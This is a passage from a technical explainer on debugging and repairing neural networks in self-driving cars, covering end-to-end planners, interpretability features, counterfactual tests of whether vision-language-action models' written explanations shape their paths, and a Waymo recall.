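Of the four approaches, changing weights has the most direct evidence that a repair removes a particular error, and the most careful measurements of the damage to other answers. Provable repair gives the strongest guarantee, but only for inputs that someone can specify. Collecting more training images is probably the most useful approach for a perception network in service, because it can teach the network a distinction it lacks, but retraining may change any other answer. Correcting the training program carries the same risk and helps only if the program contains a mistake. Concept methods can help an engineer decide which images to collect or which weights to examine, but they have the weakest record of finding an unknown error.

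Nearly all of this evidence comes from fixed sets of inputs, such as Arachne's traffic signs, Fujitsu's cars and HUDD's automotive images, which do not change in response to what the network does. Shaw and colleagues distinguish such tests from closed-loop tests, where the system's actions affect what it senses next. None of the 15 papers they reviewed has a title about repairing a neural network, although such work was eligible if it dealt with driving.

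Direct editing has worked on a network that drives in at least one closed-loop experiment. Nusrat and Nusrat describe the experiment, in which Takehi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra repair a network that controlled a simulated car. The network had failed every attempt at its task before the language model changed 6,073 of its 171,664 weights, or 3.5%. Repairing a controller that always fails differs from correcting a rare perception error, however, because such a controller has no successful drives for a repair to damage.

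A closed-loop test matters because the number of images a repair breaks is a poor measure of the risk on the road. Suppose a repair stops `brake_model` from reacting to the red truck but makes it wrong on one in every 1,000 images it used to get right. At 20 images a second, that is one new error every 50 seconds on average. Scattered errors may make the car brake a twentieth of a second late, which nobody will notice, but if they all occur while the car approaches the same partly hidden red light, it may drive through the light.

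## Driving systems that are one large network

In an end-to-end system, one network, or a chain of networks trained as one, turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. DAVE-2 was an early example. Developers of a modular system decide what each stage should pass to the next. Training an end-to-end system adjusts all of it together to improve the final path or commands, so developers don't have to decide what perception should output.

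Some of these networks still produce readable intermediate outputs, such as an overhead map of the occupied space around the car or the predicted paths of other road users. Others go directly from images to a path for the car. Vision-language-action models, which combine image and language processing with driving, can also write out a reason before they act.

Tesla moved towards the direct design in 2024. According to its release notes, version 12 of Full Self-Driving replaced more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code with a single end-to-end network for city streets. Waymo has kept more structure. In December 2025, it described a system that it can train as a whole but that still produces structured descriptions of objects and roads, with a separate layer to check the planned path. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) reports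 that Wayve, a British company, is putting end-to-end models on public streets.

NVIDIA publishes a family of vision-language-action models called Alpamayo. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page lists versions with 10 to 34 billion weights, the latest of which became available in August 2026. Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* names six companies building on NVIDIA's driving computers, which can run either Alpamayo software or a carmaker's own. As of October 2026, none of these projects was a full commercial service.

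### What the older tools lose

An end-to-end system has no messages between modules to compare and no module parameters to search, so ROCAS can find only the triggering object, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. HINT needs source code and design documents, and its developers call end-to-end driving "a different setting". Shaw and colleagues left such systems out of their review, partly because many debugging techniques rely on access to separate modules.

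It is also harder for engineers to replace a module's output with the true value. A simulator can supply every pedestrian's true position, but the layers of a network pass along long lists of numbers, and nobody knows which numbers a perfect network would have produced. If the network also outputs a map of occupied space, engineers can compare that map with the truth. But correcting the map may not change the planned path, because the network may not use the map to plan.

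Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) write in *Driving the Wrong Way* that developers are left to change the data and retrain repeatedly, "guided mainly by best guesses".

Some ordinary code remains. Gagvani and colleagues' planner predicts speeds and rates of turn, and a fixed formula converts them into positions. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes separate steps that prepare Alpamayo's inputs and process its outputs. A programmer can make a mistake in any of these steps, and the usual tools can still find it.

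### What an engineer can still do

A system with fewer handwritten rules has fewer places where one module can mishandle another's output. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her label changed. A network that plans directly from images needs no labels, so it needs no such rule. The Apollo bug that gave a drifting truck the wrong direction was also in handwritten code that used another module's output. However, a network can learn equally harmful behavior from its training data, and engineers then have no rule to find and delete.

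Engineers can still change the scene and rerun the system, sometimes without a simulator. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, removed objects from real driving footage. They took the object named in a model's stated reason for acting, outlined it in every frame and camera view where it appeared, and used an image-editing network to fill in the background. The network also removes the object's shadows and reflections, which could otherwise reveal that it had been there. People rated the network's results 4.61 out of 5 on average.

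An engineer could erase the red truck from LAV's camera images in the same way. This would show whether the truck triggered the decision to brake, but not what would have happened next.

Alpamayo produces a path by refining random noise in steps, so a replay must also reproduce the random choices, as with Monte Carlo dropout. Manalu and colleagues therefore compared runs that used the same random seed.

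### Looking inside a planner

Gagvani and colleagues tested whether an end-to-end planner contains features that people can recognise. Their planner receives an image from the front camera, the car's recent motion, and a route instruction to go left, right or straight. It first turns the motion and the instruction into a list of 384 numbers, called the query. Four processing blocks then add information from the image to the query. The planner uses the result to propose a set of paths, gives each one a penalty score, and picks the path with the lowest score.

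The planner was trained on 250,000 samples from Waymo's public driving data. On other recorded drives, its paths averaged 1.40 metres from the reference path, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three existing planners. Its design is simple, but it performs well enough to be worth studying.

Everything the planner uses to propose paths passes through the query, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on it. They then linked features that tended to be active in the same scenes, which gave four groups of 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. The groups matched left turns, right turns, slow driving straight ahead and fast driving straight ahead, though not necessarily in that order. When the researchers assigned each scene to its most active group, the group matched the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes.

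That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the planner receives the route instruction as an input and most scenes involved driving straight. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. This implies that between 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would have been right that often.

A more useful test measured how much the features depend on the image by running 9,000 images through the planner, each with three route instructions and two histories of motion. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came only from the route and the car's past motion. An engineer investigating a misread traffic light would be interested in the third that depends on the image.

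To find features that respond to particular objects, the researchers used an image-editing model to change the colour of a traffic light, for example, or to add or remove a stop sign. They kept all other inputs the same, so any change in the features came from the edit. Some features responded consistently to these edits.

The researchers also changed individual features and let the planner choose again. The new value of a feature was

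z′ = max(0, z + αs),

where z is the old value, s is a scaling factor for that feature, and α sets the size and direction of the change. If z is 0.4 and s is 0.2, setting α to 2 doubles the feature to 0.8, while setting it to −2 switches it off. As α increased, the chosen path shifted steadily, with changes in its sideways position, its curvature or the amount of braking.

Gagvani and colleagues evaluated their planner on recorded drives, so their results do not show whether a car would drive safely if a feature were changed. The features also improved the planner only slightly. A small extra network that used them to correct the costs reduced path-selection error by 3.44%.

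Motzkus and Bernhard's method is closer to how an engineer would investigate a failure. They study planners that give each possible path separate scores for qualities such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. They replace one internal feature with its average value and measure how much each score changes. If a car runs a red light, an engineer can start with the features that most affect the traffic-light score. Suppressing features linked to bad decisions improved several driving measures, including compliance with traffic lights, without retraining.

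Similar methods work on larger models that process language. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) identifies features for speed and direction in models that control robots, and changes the robot's behaviour by adjusting them. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) chooses its features in advance, so it can compare them with known values instead of having someone interpret them afterwards. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), changing the internal representation of a visual concept changed the model's description of the scene accordingly. This is evidence that the model uses the representation to describe scenes, but not that it would use it to drive.

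### Does the written reason explain the action?

Alpamayo generates a short explanation, which NVIDIA calls a chain of causation, before it produces a path. The explanation may be, for example, that the car is stopping for a pedestrian in the crosswalk. NVIDIA says these explanations help developers tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action generation. If so, they would restore some of the ability to locate faults that developers lost when one network replaced separate modules.

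Alpamayo's design allows it to compute a path mostly from the images and make little use of its written explanation. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part that produces the path has access to the language model's internal values for the images, the car's past motion and the prompt, as well as for the explanation.

Manalu and colleagues tested this by changing the text. They let each model write its explanation, replaced it with an edited version, and measured how far the path moved on average. Because even a harmless change of wording can move the path, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. They also blanked the cameras to see how strongly each model depended on its images. These are some of the results, in metres:

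| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | less than 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

ORION's results come from a different set of drives. Its path depended on having some text, but changing the text to a different instruction affected the path no more than paraphrasing it did. Alpamayo 1.5's path changed with the meaning of the text, although deleting the text moved the path no further than a paraphrase did.

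For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the end of the path an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could easily matter on a road. Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak because rewriting the decision had at most about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, but blanking the cameras is an extreme change.

They also checked whether each model's path went in the direction stated in its output. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of drives, but Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155. Alpamayo's result may partly reflect how they measured direction, which was by the side on which the path ended. Its output often describes small adjustments, such as nudging left around a parked truck. If the road bends to the right, a car can nudge left and still end up on the right.

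Researchers at Uber found a much stronger effect in simulation (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *VLADriveBench*). They had Alpamayo 1.5 drive along an empty road and replaced its explanations with text about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, it had travelled 20 metres less than it did with its own explanations. The researchers then put a pedestrian near the kerb and supplied text saying the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when it used its own text. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, the false text had no effect.

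The two studies agree better than these results suggest. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real footage, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that unfamiliar simulated images probably made the model rely more on text, so they treat their effects as upper limits. Manalu and colleagues used real footage and found a smaller effect. Both studies found that ORION does not act on the meaning of its text. Nguyen and colleagues could slow it down more by repeating the word "depicts" than by giving it a coherent explanation that had accompanied braking.

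ORION's explanations still matched its actions more often than Alpamayo's did in the Uber tests, probably because both the text and the path depended on the same images. So an investigator who checked only that the explanation fitted the crash could easily be misled.

Treating the explanation as a hypothesis to test is safer. Suppose Alpamayo stopped for a red truck and wrote that the light was red. An engineer could replace the text with "the road is clear" and run the same images with the same random seed. If the car no longer stopped, the false statement contributed to the failure. If it still stopped, the images were enough to cause the stop without it. Nguyen and colleagues first checked that putting a model's own text back in changed nothing. The difference was exactly zero in all 24 experiments, and repeated runs of a modular system rarely agree so closely.

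This test works only when there is an explanation to edit. Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller version for use in cars, writes one only when needed, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). If it misses a danger, it may treat the situation as routine and write nothing. NVIDIA also uses a separate model to score explanations and rewards good ones during training. This may make them more accurate, but an explanation can describe the scene accurately without having determined the path.

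Some researchers are trying to strengthen the connection between a model's reasoning and its path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking during the drive whether the two agree. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) trains a model on explanations taken from a rule-based planner's internal records of the constraints and safety checks that produced each path. These explanations are accurate, but the trained network could still learn to imitate the explanation and the path separately. To find out, someone would have to edit the network's explanation and see whether the path changes.

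### What a recall can explain

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it hit a telephone pole at 13 km/h. Waymo recalled 672 cars the following month. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, that its software had given the pole a low "damage score". The map also lacked a hard edge between the road and the pole. For the recall, Waymo changed how the software treats poles and added such edges to the map.

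Because this explanation identified a quantity inside the software and a feature missing from the map, the regulator could ask which other objects had low scores and which other alleys lacked an edge. Waymo made both changes, so the regulator could not tell from the remedy whether either one alone would have been enough.

A network that turns images directly into a path might contain no damage score and use no map. Its manufacturer could still erase the pole from the footage to confirm that the pole was involved, retrain the network, and show that the new version avoids it. But the regulator would have no named fault to look for elsewhere, so it would have to judge the remedy by how many other poles the manufacturer had tested and whether the retrained network had become worse at anything else.
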